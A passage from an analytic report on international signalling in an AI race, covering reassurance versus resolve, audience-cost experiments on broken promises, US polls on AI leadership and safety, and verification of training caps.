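A rival needs less reassurance if it isn't sure that AI can deliver dominance. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that dominance is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first if so, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then abuse its position. The combined chance of that outcome is 10 per cent, which is below the one-in-five threshold, so Beijing would hold back even without a signal. If Beijing were certain that the United States was about to become dominant, the chance would be 50 per cent, and Washington would have to do a great deal to bring it down to 20. Patell and Guest add that if a rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to last until then.

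Doubt about achieving dominance does less to restore the separating signal. In the earlier example, a racer gets 10 from ordinary trust and faces costs of 14, so a prospect of dominance worth 4 would cover the difference. If dominance is worth 100, a 4% chance of success is enough. A rival could take a signature as proof of sincerity only if it believed that the racer itself thought dominance almost impossible.

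The content of a government's warnings can therefore affect how much reassurance it must offer. A warning that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world gives a rival strong reason to expect American dominance, and makes a promise of restraint harder to believe. The rival has little reason to expect that dominance if the warning is that nobody may be able to control superintelligence.

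### Signalling peaceful intent and signalling resolve

In international politics generally, showing peaceful intentions may be harder than showing resolve, as Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. In reassurance, a state tries to convince another that their goals are compatible. In coercive bargaining, it tries to convince the other that it cares enough about something to fight for it.

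A rising state's threats are believable because a state that threatens to fight today will be even more willing to fight when it is stronger. Its friendly behaviour is harder to interpret because it might only show that the state is still too weak to behave otherwise. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, whose cooperation American observers found hard to interpret because a hostile China would also have cooperated while it grew stronger. If AI is about to make the United States much stronger, Beijing has the same difficulty interpreting American restraint.

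Sincere reassurance is also riskier than a sincere threat. A state that intends to carry out a threat loses nothing by making it publicly, but a peaceful state that reduces its forces becomes more vulnerable to everybody, including countries that promised nothing in return. An American compute cap meant to reassure China could also leave the United States weaker against Russia. Sincere governments may therefore offer only modest gestures, which insincere ones can copy. Similarly, signing an arms control agreement is good evidence of peaceful aims only if the agreement favours the other side. A cap that preserved the American lead would also suit a United States that sought dominance, so China would learn little from Washington's signature.

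A state's motives are also harder to read when it is reassuring a rival than when it is bargaining. A government might pause a training run because it fears an accident, is short of electricity or faces an election, and it has an incentive to give whichever explanation its rival would like best. In bargaining, states benefit from being honest about their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they value most. Yoder describes a model by Robert Trager in which a state that admits to caring less about one issue becomes more believable on another. In the 1960s, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible. By the same reasoning, a government that openly refused to risk an AI catastrophe might be more convincing when it said it would fight for Taiwan. That would contradict the idea that fear of AI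 makes a state look timid everywhere, but it is an extrapolation from a model that isn't about AI.

Yoder bases the claim about costs on the signals that scholars have identified so far, and says that how often states use each kind is an empirical question. Yoder still thinks reassurance is possible. The receiving state can make signals more informative by taking some precautions whatever the sender does, because the sender then gains less by pretending to be friendly. For example, if China kept taking precautions even after the United States signed a safety commitment, an American government that intended to race anyway would gain less by signing.

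Some measures strengthen both a state's promise to stop and its threat to race. A government could pass a law that caps its training runs as long as inspectors confirm that the rival has capped its own, and that lifts the cap automatically if they find a breach. Patell and Guest point to something similar in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. An unconditional unilateral cap strengthens the promise but weakens the threat.

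Even spending on safety can be ambiguous. Quek counts bomb shelters as a signal of resolve, because a state that has built them would suffer less in a war. A large programme to contain runaway AI systems would likewise make racing less dangerous for the state that paid for it. Unless the state also accepted a cap, a rival could reasonably see the programme as preparation for a race.

### Fixing the signal in advance

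The weakness position concerns threats, and *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, September 2026) compares ways of making threats believable. In its model, a defender holds something a challenger may try to take, and only the defender knows whether it is resolved enough to fight. The defender can show resolve by spending money or by creating an audience cost, which it incurs only if it is challenged and backs down.

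In one illustration, the prize is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an irresolute one, and two in five possible challengers would stay away if they were sure the defender would fight. An irresolute defender could therefore gain 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 by appearing resolved, so a resolved one has to spend 0.32 to distinguish itself. An audience cost would have to be larger, about 0.53, because a bluffer incurs it only if challenged. But neither type incurs it, since irresolute defenders don't bluff and resolved ones don't back down. A resolved defender therefore does better with audience costs than with spending whenever it can make them large enough.

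Spending can be the better signal if the defender can't create an audience cost large enough to deter bluffing. In a second illustration, two in three challengers would stay away from a defender who was sure to fight, so bluffing is more tempting. Deterring it would now take an audience cost of 1.02, but the defender can create at most 0.6. Irresolute defenders therefore bluff, challengers become suspicious, and some of them attack defenders who really will fight. Spending is then better if irresolute defenders are common enough. Audience costs never make war less likely than spending does in this model, and they often make it more likely. Small audience costs encourage bluffs that challengers test, and very large ones can force an irresolute defender into a war it would rather have avoided.

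Sawada and colleagues also propose a cheaper form of spending. Before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, the state passes a law that fixes which visible act it will take at each level of resolve. Because the law gives the act its meaning, the cheapest act that others can distinguish is enough. This is always better than audience costs that are too small to stop bluffing, and it makes war no more likely than ordinary spending does. It can also reverse the usual meaning of spending. If the state is more likely to be resolved than not, it saves money by committing to spend when it is irresolute and do nothing when it is resolved.

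The American DEFCON system, which ties threat levels to fixed states of military readiness, already has some of these features. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara complained that the alert was using up spare parts, but he advised against lowering it that day because Moscow would notice at once.

A legislature could apply the idea to AI warnings by requiring in advance that the government publish the result and suspend similar training runs if a model crosses a certain danger threshold in tests. Rivals would then know that a warning came from the rule and not from a negotiator looking for advantage, and they could also learn something from the absence of a warning. The scheme works only if the government can't tamper with the tests, and Sawada and colleagues leave the case of imperfect commitment to future research.

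In this model, spending can make up for weak audience costs because a resolved defender values the prize more than a bluffer does. The incentives reverse when a state tries to reassure others during a shift in power, because the government with the worst intentions has the most to gain from being trusted. A rule would show what a government believes today, but not how a far more powerful successor would behave. The model is therefore more useful to a cautious state that wants to keep its threats believable than to one that wants others to trust its promises.

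### What verification adds

Penalties for breaking a promise work only if somebody finds out. Voters can't punish a secret breach, and the holder of an escrow deposit wouldn't know to keep it. Verification also changes who would sign. In the earlier example, a false signature brought a racer a gain of 110 and a loss of 14. If inspectors catch a secret sprint with probability q, and a racer who is caught loses both the trust and the prospect of dominance, signing is worth (1 − q) × 110 − 14. This falls below zero once q exceeds about 87 per cent. A signature would then be informative again, but it would not be if inspectors caught only half of all cheats.

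In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the 2024 American election, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage considers how states and companies could reach such a standard. Brundage argues that AI is hard to vouch for because one system has so many uses, and because the evidence that would reassure outsiders may also expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Volkswagen managed to deceive regulators about emissions even though cars are much simpler than AI. Brundage is still fairly hopeful, because outsiders can track inputs that AI depends on, such as computing power, and because adversaries have managed to inspect one another's nuclear weapons facilities. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet and American scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. Brundage wants similar trials for AI, starting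 with companies, and rewards for whistleblowers anywhere who report secret data centres or rigged tests.

Claims about the size of a training run in a declared data centre are probably among the easiest to check, because inspectors can count chips and measure how they are used. Claims that no secret models exist are harder to check, and so are claims about what a known model will refuse to do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo its safety training, so inspectors would also have to confirm that nobody had altered the model since they tested it.

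Inspectors cannot check what a government will want in ten years. A promise to stay under a training cap is much easier to verify than a promise never to abuse dominance, because a breach of the cap could be discovered while the rival still had time to respond.

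## Experiments and polls on whether citizens punish broken promises

A government that binds itself with a public promise relies on someone to punish it for breaking that promise, and in most of the theory voters do so.

Political scientists had trouble measuring this penalty in real crises because of a selection effect, meaning that the crises we can observe are not a random sample of those that could have happened. A leader who expected to suffer badly for backing down would avoid making the threat, so the worst penalties would rarely appear in the record. Historians doubt that leaders feared such penalties much. Survey researchers avoid the selection effect by inventing a crisis and varying at random what the president does in it, but their respondents are judging a fictional president from a few sentences they have just read.

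### Empty threats

Most of these experiments are based on one that Michael Tomz published in 2007, in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. American respondents read that a foreign country had sent its army into a neighbouring one. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another the president threatened to send troops if the attack continued, but sent none when it did. Respondents then rated how the president had handled the situation. Tomz randomly varied other details, including the attacker's type of government, motive and strength and the American interests at stake, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single scenario. In some versions the president also made a show of force or launched a limited attack before backing down.

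Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, put the penalty Tomz found for an empty threat at 16 percentage points of approval. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 per cent objected that the president had said one thing and done another. Excluding those who thought the president had misread the situation, the figure was 61 per cent. Most worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and a minority just thought that leaders should be honest.

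A president who abandons an AI training cap in order to race doesn't look irresolute, so the most common reason for punishing a bluff doesn't apply. The remaining reason, dislike of dishonesty, motivates only a minority.

Later researchers mostly agree that empty threats lower approval, but they disagree about what people object to. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue that a president who bluffs can lose support because some people dislike the inconsistency and some dislike the threat of force itself. They call the second effect a belligerence cost. The usual experiment combines the two because it compares the bluffer with a president who never threatened anyone. After separating them, Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the penalty varies considerably with the leader's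 constituency. Hawks tend to worry that inconsistency damages the country's reputation, while doves worry as much about the damage from belligerence.

An AI pledge would probably have its own version of the belligerence cost, because some voters want the United States to race and would dislike the pledge as soon as the president made it. Dropping it would win some of them back. A rival watching the president's approval ratings could not easily tell how much of any change came from the broken promise.

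In research with Nicholas Sambanis, described in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), Nomikos found that people mostly punish leaders who seem incompetent, meaning leaders who don't deliver the outcome people wanted or expected. Perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 per cent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. Respondents who read that Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed thought less of a president who stayed out, which narrowed the gap in approval between staying out and backing down.

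Nomikos and Sambanis also ran a placebo test. Some respondents read about an American president who backed down, and others about the leader of a named foreign country who did the same. If Americans punished bluffs to protect America's reputation, they should not have punished the foreign leaders, but they did. The test is not decisive, since an American could disapprove of a French president, for example, for damaging France's reputation. Still, it suggests that these experiments partly measure a general dislike of politicians who change course.

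If Nomikos is right, a president who dropped an AI pledge would suffer mainly when the decision looked foolish. Voters who thought the pledge was a mistake might see dropping it as good judgement. A serious accident with an advanced system would change their minds, but by then the public would be angry about the accident whether or not the president had made a promise.

Presidents can also reduce the penalty for backing down by explaining their decision. In *When Backing Down is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz told some respondents that the president had backed down after receiving new information. According to Levy and colleagues, 39 per cent approved of that president, compared with 33 per cent for one who had never got involved. The difference is not statistically significant, so the safer reading is that the explanation removed the penalty without producing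 a reward. In *Is There a Trump Effect* (2019), Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found that even a justification as vague as "in America's interest" could reduce the penalty.

### Broken promises of restraint

A government that caps its own AI work promises not to do something, and none of the presidents discussed so far broke a promise of that kind. The nearest military equivalent is a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it, which Levy and colleagues call "backing in", as opposed to "backing out" of a threat. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, and by the end of June he had called the war councils that authorised the attack at Manassas. Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and then took the country into it.

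A survey experiment in the summer of 2014 used Tomz's invasion story with 2,226 Americans. Each respondent read one of six versions and then said whether they approved.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The United States will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Troops will go if the attack continues | Sent none | 29% |
| Troops will go if the attack continues | Sent none, citing new information | 65% |
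| Troops will go if the attack continues | Sent them | 53% |
| The United States will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| The United States will stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |

To isolate the penalty for inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compare presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Of the two who kept the troops at home without explanation, the one who had threatened to send them scored 22 points lower. Of the two who sent troops without explanation, the one who had promised to stay out scored 12 points lower, though the true penalty could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 19 points. Americans therefore punished a broken promise to stay out about half as much as an empty threat.

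The table is also relevant to Kertzer and Brutger's argument, because a president who threatened and then fought did about as well as one who stayed out. On average, then, respondents did not penalize belligerence, though opposite reactions from hawks and doves could have cancelled out.

The last row matters most for AI. In the version with new information, the president had received fresh intelligence that joining the war was in American interests, and military experts agreed. Approval rose from 41 to 51 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the 53 per cent for a president who had threatened to fight and did. A president who gave a reason for breaking a promise of restraint therefore faced no detectable penalty. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues separated the intelligence from the expert support and found that either one reduced the penalty, the intelligence by slightly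 more.

Many respondents seem to have assumed that new information explained the broken promise. Among people who read nothing about new information, those who saw a broken promise to stay out were 8 points more likely to assume that the president had received some than those who saw an empty threat. Levy and colleagues suggest that people also punish a broken promise to stay out less because a threat names the event that will trigger it. People can easily check whether a president kept a threat such as "Troops will go if the attack continues". A promise to stay out names no such event, and people may take it to apply only "at this time".

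This second explanation implies that voters can hold a government to a specific promise more easily than to a vague one, though nobody has tested this on AI. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" gives voters no clear way to tell whether the government has broken it. If the government promises to stay below a stated amount of computing power until a stated date, anyone who learns the size of the training run can check whether it has kept the promise. Levy and colleagues proposed varying the firmness of the promise in later experiments, from "we will not intervene" to "under no circumstances will we ever intervene".

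In answers to follow-up questions, respondents were only 8 points more likely to call the president incompetent after a broken promise to stay out, and they saw little harm to America's general reputation. Yet the share who thought other countries would doubt future American promises rose by more than 30 points, about as much as after an empty threat. New information reduced this worry only modestly. Citizens apparently expected foreigners to hold the broken promise against the United States but were fairly relaxed about it themselves. If they are right about foreigners, a broken AI pledge would hurt the United States more in later negotiations than it would hurt the president in the polls.

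Even the 12-point penalty may not be reliable. In *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. They too found that people punish leaders who back out of threats, but a leader who broke a promise to stay out received no less support than one who behaved consistently. Takei and Paolino suggest that the literature may have overstated how much inconsistency matters, or that the penalty may depend on the period or the context. The penalty may also have been small from the start, since the 2014 result was compatible with one as small as 4 points.

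These findings fit Patell and Guest's doubt about tying hands, that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. They don't settle the question, though, because the president in Levy and colleagues' story was speaking to Americans at least as much as to any foreign government, and did not make the promise in exchange for anything. A mutual AI limit would be an agreement, which voters might take more seriously. Breaking a promise to stay out of a war also puts soldiers in danger immediately, which many people would notice more than a larger training run.

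In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), an experiment on international agreements, Stephen Chaudoin found that people who already had a view on the policy cared little whether the leader had kept the agreement. They judged the leader by whether they liked the policy. By this logic, the people most likely to punish a leader simply for breaking an AI pledge are those with no strong view on AI, who are also the least likely to hear that it was broken.

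### What AI polls measure

Whether an AI audience exists depends first on what citizens want. Four organisations have polled Americans about this since the spring of 2025. Among them, the Pew Research Center surveyed its own standing panel for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). RAND, a research institute that works on security policy, funded *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) from its own income and philanthropic gifts. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), by the head of product at the commercial pollster Change Research, reports the main result without percentages and directs readers to the firm's data service for the full figures.

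The AI Policy Institute wrote the questions and ran the poll for its own *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), whose title states the institute's conclusion. It recruited respondents from online panels that people join voluntarily. However, the institute published the full wording of its questions, and says the pollster YouGov got similar answers when the institute commissioned it to repeat some of them in 2023.

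| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | How important is it that the United States is the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| RAND | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | How important is it, from 0 to 10, that the United States is the world leader in AI? | 37% gave a 10, 72% gave 6 or more |
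| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Would you want stricter AI rules even if they might cede the lead to China? | A majority chose stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation? | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe? | 66% to 21% |

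Most of the gap between RAND's 72 per cent and Pew's 43 per cent comes from which answers each organisation counts. RAND counts everybody above the midpoint of its scale. Counting only those who gave a 9 or a 10 would lower its figure to about 45 per cent, and adding the people who answered "somewhat" would raise Pew's to 77. The two surveys may have found much the same spread of opinion, so the gap is not good evidence that Americans cooled on the race in the year between them.

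In the AI Policy Institute's own results, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. Asked about a local data centre, 57 per cent chose a ban over a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent chose the identically worded ban over one with safety requirements and job protections. Similarly, 63 per cent preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21 per cent preferred the same ban to mandatory standards. Most people seem to have no fixed opinion on a ban and to reject whichever option sounds more reckless or drastic.

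Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across the institute's eight versions of the question. The highest figures, such as the 86 per cent who want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, came from agree-or-disagree statements. Respondents tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement, particularly when it mentions no drawbacks. The institute's forced-choice questions did include drawbacks, and its description of them lists slower innovation but not falling behind China.

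Change Research asked about China directly, so its result is more relevant to a contest between states. In March 2025 it had asked a similar question that described the cost of stricter rules as American companies becoming less competitive globally, and a majority favoured stricter rules across party lines. In April 2026 it described the cost as potentially losing the lead to China. A majority of voters still chose stricter rules, but Swartz says only that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Republicans' opinions could have shifted in a year, or mentioning China could have made the choice harder. Without the percentages it is difficult to say more. The 2025 survey also found majority support for keeping America's lead and for slowing China down.

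RAND researchers found a similar combination of views in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). They presented 2,000 American adults with six options for overseeing the most powerful AI systems, including the US government, a private company and no oversight. Respondents had just rated American dominance in AI as very important and Chinese dominance as very unwelcome, but they most trusted multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business.

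That does not quite agree with Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In their conjoint experiment, each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare, and chose one from each pair. Each proposal would either protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, be written by governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so that researchers could work out how much each one affected the choices.

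Across all seven countries, people were about 12 points more likely to choose a package aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. That was roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. But respondents in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for an AI race, were the least interested in international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa favoured international regulation. On warfare, where respondents as a whole leaned furthest towards international rules, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national ones.

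The RAND result and the American half of this one may again differ because of the questions. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust with the most powerful systems, which can bring catastrophe to mind. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about employers, police forces and armies, and set "national" against "international" without saying who the foreign partners would be. The AI Policy Institute did specify partners, and found 55 per cent in favour of coordinating safety standards with allies and 26 per cent against, but an agreement that slowed the race would have to include China.

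Chinese respondents supported regulation as strongly as anyone, averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.40 in the United States. But their preference for safety over innovation was weaker, and it fell just short of statistical significance once Lundgren and Tallberg weighted the sample to match the population. Chinese citizens also cannot vote a leader out for breaking a pledge, although Takei, Moon and Imada found in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) that Americans perceived audience costs of about the same size for a dictatorship as for a democracy.

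Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of the three. The first group cared markedly less about safety relative to innovation. A president who dropped a cap might therefore meet less resistance among the people presidents hear from most.

### From supporting a rule to punishing its repeal

All of these polls measure which policy people prefer, not the audience cost of breaking a promise. Suppose 60 per cent of voters would approve of a president who promised a training cap and kept it, 45 per cent of one who never promised or imposed a cap, and 38 per cent of one who promised a cap and then dropped it. Approval is 22 points lower for the president who drops the cap than for the one who keeps it. But 15 of those points reflect what voters think of having no cap, and the president would also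 have gone without them by never adopting one. The audience cost is the remaining 7 points, which come from breaking the promise.

All 22 points matter to a rival judging whether the president will stick to the cap, but only 7 of them come from having announced it in public. Polls in which majorities want safety rules are evidence about the other 15, which reflect opposition to racing itself. If those majorities are as firm as the AI Policy Institute believes, an American promise of restraint would be somewhat believable whether or not voters cared about consistency.

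It is hard to judge how firm these views are. People can tell a pollster that they want mandatory standards and then vote on the cost of living. The AI Policy Institute found that 74 per cent of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but respondents can predict this without intending to change their own vote. A cap would also have opponents. Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans, but only 34 per cent of Democrats, think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. If, as Kertzer and Brutger argue, the penalty depends on whose support the president needs, a Republican president might face a smaller penalty than a Democratic one for letting a cap lapse.

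The larger difficulty is that a president could easily find an excuse to break the promise. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, a president could break a promise of restraint with no detectable loss of approval if new intelligence and expert opinion supported the decision. A president who wanted to abandon a cap would have both. Advisers could say that the technology had turned out safer than feared, or intelligence agencies could report that China was secretly training a larger model. Many voters are ready to believe something like this. Pew found that 36 per cent of Americans think China is more advanced than the United States in developing AI, while 12 per cent think the opposite and a third are not sure.

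An accusation of cheating would be an even better excuse than new evidence about safety. If the pledge was to stop as long as China stopped, a president who accused China of cheating would not be admitting to a broken promise. Since the evidence would be secret, voters would have to take the president's word. Many would, and Beijing could foresee that when deciding how much to trust an American promise.

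Verification could therefore help create an audience as well as catch cheating. If the agreement named a body to decide whether each side was complying, a president who claimed that China had broken it would have to contradict that body in public. The pledge would also have the definite trigger that the promise to "stay out" lacked. But party loyalty might well decide whether American voters believed foreign inspectors over their own president.

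No respondent in these experiments read about a president who broke a promise to limit AI. The polls on AI never mention a broken commitment, and the experiments on broken commitments, apart from Chaudoin's, concern the use of force. Every figure for how much the public would punish a leader for breaking an AI pledge is therefore an extrapolation. The current evidence gives a rival little reason to think that public opinion alone would hold an American president to such a pledge.

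A direct test would be fairly easy to build on Levy and colleagues' design. One group would read that the president never proposed a cap on AI training and the country carried on without one. A second would read that the president promised a cap and kept the promise, and a third that the president promised a cap and dropped it. The sample would need to match the population by age. Levy and colleagues recruited theirs online, and 86 per cent of it was under 44, compared with 44 per cent of American adults. Such a skew could badly distort the result on AI, since 26 per cent of Americans under 30 told Pew that leading in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 56 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

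The most useful groups would read that the president dropped the cap because secret intelligence showed that China was cheating. Half of them would also read that international inspectors had found no cheating.

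## Experiments on what foreign observers infer

A costly signal changes a rival's beliefs only if the rival reads it as the sender meant it. Most models of signalling assume that rivals do. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) tested this assumption in three controlled experiments, in which senders could pay a cost to show resolve and receivers saw whether they paid. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts. But the receivers did not give way as the senders expected, and the payments did not make the threats more credible to them.

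A gap like this could discourage sincere governments from binding themselves. In the earlier example of a training cap with inspections, a sincere state gained 10 from being trusted and lost 4 by signing. If the rival reads the signature correctly with probability r, a sincere state can expect 10r − 4 from signing, so it refuses to sign if r is below 40 per cent. If a rival that misreads the signature also takes it as a sign of weakness, and the state loses a further 5 as a result, it refuses if r is below 60 per cent.

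In other experiments the receivers did respond. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, put a crisis scenario to members of the Israeli Knesset, who make real decisions about war, and to members of the public. Both sunk costs and tied hands raised their estimates of a state's resolve. The results may differ because Quek's receivers had to decide whether to give way, whereas survey respondents could call a state resolved without conceding anything. The size of the cost may matter too. In the later work on four signalling mechanisms, Quek found that each could make a threat more credible when the cost was high.

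The legislators' general outlook on foreign policy affected how credible they found a signal, but their military and political experience did not. So if the American government capped its own AI training, it could not count on experienced Chinese officials to understand the gesture better than novices.

Quek also points out that policymakers rarely cite the logic of sinking costs when they send costly signals. If American officials didn't think of a five-billion-dollar testing laboratory as a signal, Beijing would have little reason to see it as one.

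### Threats and the voters behind them

Tying hands requires more of a rival than sinking costs does, because the rival has to notice the commitment and also believe that people in another country would punish their leader for breaking it. Takei, Moon and Imada examined that belief in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, a survey of 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Respondents read about a dispute in 2035 over an American military base in "Country B". The leader of a neighbouring rival, "Country A", either said nothing or threatened to remove the base by force if the United States did not withdraw. They also randomly varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship.

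Respondents first said how likely an attack was. They then learned that the United States had stayed and Country A had done nothing, and estimated whether Country A's people approved of how their leader had handled the situation. This order avoids asking people whether a threat is credible when they already know it was empty.

Foreign observers expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. American presidents lost less, 16 and 22 points, for empty threats in the domestic experiments by Tomz and by Levy and colleagues. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is loose, but foreigners may overestimate how harshly voters punish a bluff. An overestimate would help the leader, because a rival acts on the punishment it expects.

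Before respondents knew the outcome, a threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 percentage points when a democracy made it and by 23.7 when a dictatorship did. Neither this difference nor the difference in expected punishment was statistically significant. In an experiment by Renshon and others in the United States, Britain, Israel and South Korea, respondents thought autocracies much more likely than democracies to carry out threats. These answers therefore don't support the idea that only elected leaders can bind themselves to their threats.

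These results do not prove that people believed the threat because they expected voters to punish a bluff. A leader who threatens an attack also reveals an interest in the base, which alone could make an attack seem likelier. Takei, Moon and Imada also did not ask about broken promises of restraint, which matter for an AI cap because Beijing might trust an American promise if it wrongly thought American voters would enforce it.

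If audience costs explain why threats work, public threats should work better than private ones, since voters can't punish a leader for a bluff they never heard. Two conjoint experiments on crisis threats give this idea modest support. In the first, American respondents thought a country more likely to stand firm after either a public or a private threat. Public threats had a slightly larger effect, and the pattern of answers was consistent with audience costs. In the second, it made almost no difference whether the threat was public or private. Respondents believed precise threats more than vague ones, and were less likely to believe a leader who justified a threat by the need to protect the country's reputation.

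Threats about AI could easily be made precise. "We will resume training above the ceiling thirty days after inspectors report a breach" is more precise than a vow to do whatever it takes to win. A government that worries about looking weak might also voice its fears privately and keep its public statements firm. If publicity adds little to a threat, it would lose little by making its threats privately too. But neither experiment tested an admission of fear, so it is unknown whether a rival would read a private admission differently from a public one.

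### What observers use to judge resolve

Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021) studied the question more broadly by describing a crisis between "Country A" and "Country B" to American citizens and varying the countries' circumstances, records and signals. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, report that respondents judged resolve mainly by capabilities, stakes, costly signals and behaviour in past crises. These effects did not vary with education or foreign-policy preferences, and the results largely held for a sample of Knesset members.

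*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, provides some of the figures needed to rank these influences roughly on a common scale. The researchers measured belief in threats and belief in promises separately. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising the government in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. China threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses and promises peaceful relations if it agrees. Experts in the story take "active measures" to mean provocations against American forces.

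Cebul and colleagues varied whether the United States or China had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide the Paracel Islands with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how likely China was to challenge American forces if Washington refused China's demand and if Washington gave in. The first rating measures the credibility of China's threat, and the second measures the credibility of its promise.

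The table compares these results with the effect of a threat in Takei, Moon and Imada's experiment. The figures in brackets are each change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much respondents' answers varied, which makes results on different scales comparable.

| What respondents learned about the foreign state | Belief in its threat | Belief in its promise |
|---|---|---|
| It made a threat instead of saying nothing | Up 22 to 24 percentage points (at least 0.44) | Not measured |
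| It had military superiority in the region | Up 0.40 on the 0–4 scale (0.39) | Down 0.18 (0.15) |
| It had kept an earlier bargain instead of demanding more | No detectable change | Up 0.34 (0.28) |

Making a threat had a slightly larger estimated effect on whether people expected an attack than the state's capabilities did, but the two estimates are too close to rank because they come from different samples and scenarios. A record of restraint had no measurable effect. A state that makes a threat is also telling people directly that it may attack, so a large effect was likely.

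The table omits interests because Cebul and colleagues kept them constant and Takei, Moon and Imada varied them only as background. But *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations* found in a survey experiment that only two contextual factors, the state's reputation and its interest in the issue, consistently affected how people judged a new leader's resolve. On this evidence, Beijing would judge a new American president's statements about AI partly by what earlier presidents had done.

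The table also shows that losing military superiority made China's threats less believable, whereas a record of restraint did not. If this held for AI, a safety cap would make American threats less believable mainly by taking away the United States' lead, and a rival would not doubt them merely because Washington had kept to a limit. The estimate for restraint is not precise enough to rule out a fall in threat credibility of up to about 0.2 on the 0–4 scale, half the effect of military superiority.

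This result is also hard to apply to AI. The restrained China in the story had kept a bargain over islands and was now making a new demand backed by a threat. It showed no sign of fear, so respondents had no reason to think it dreaded a confrontation. A government that caps its AI work because it fears the technology gives observers such a reason. The result therefore supports keeping agreements more than it supports admitting fear.

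Most of these experiments use unnamed countries or American respondents, so they leave out much of what people in Asia would bring to a real dispute. Chubb and colleagues surveyed 13,051 people in 11 Indo-Pacific countries in 2022 about a crisis between China and their own country. They asked separately how likely China was to use force, to impose economic punishment and to back down. People who rated China's military and economic power more highly also thought it more resolved, but dislike of China predicted high estimates of its resolve about as strongly as its perceived power.

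This was a survey without random assignment, so the dislike could result from seeing China as resolved. But if hostility does affect people's judgement, that is evidence against the weakness position. A Chinese official who distrusts the United States may hear an American president call AI deadly and still expect the Americans to race. The Chinese experts who saw the September 2026 calls for a slowdown as one more way to contain China reasoned much like this. Such an audience would still believe American threats but dismiss American promises, so the main drawback of caution would be that it earned little trust.

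The people making that judgement in Beijing would probably also do so as a group. Chubb and colleagues cite research by Wayne and others, who found that groups tend to rate an adversary's resolve higher than individuals do. Almost all the evidence here comes from people who answered alone.

It also helps to distinguish between kinds of resolve. In the 2012 standoff over Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea, Beijing kept its navy away but applied economic and political pressure until it controlled the shoal. An observer who asked only whether China would fight would have misjudged its resolve. Likewise, a state that is afraid to race on AI may be quite willing to impose sanctions or restrict exports, and rivals who asked only whether it would race could misjudge it.

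### Promises of restraint

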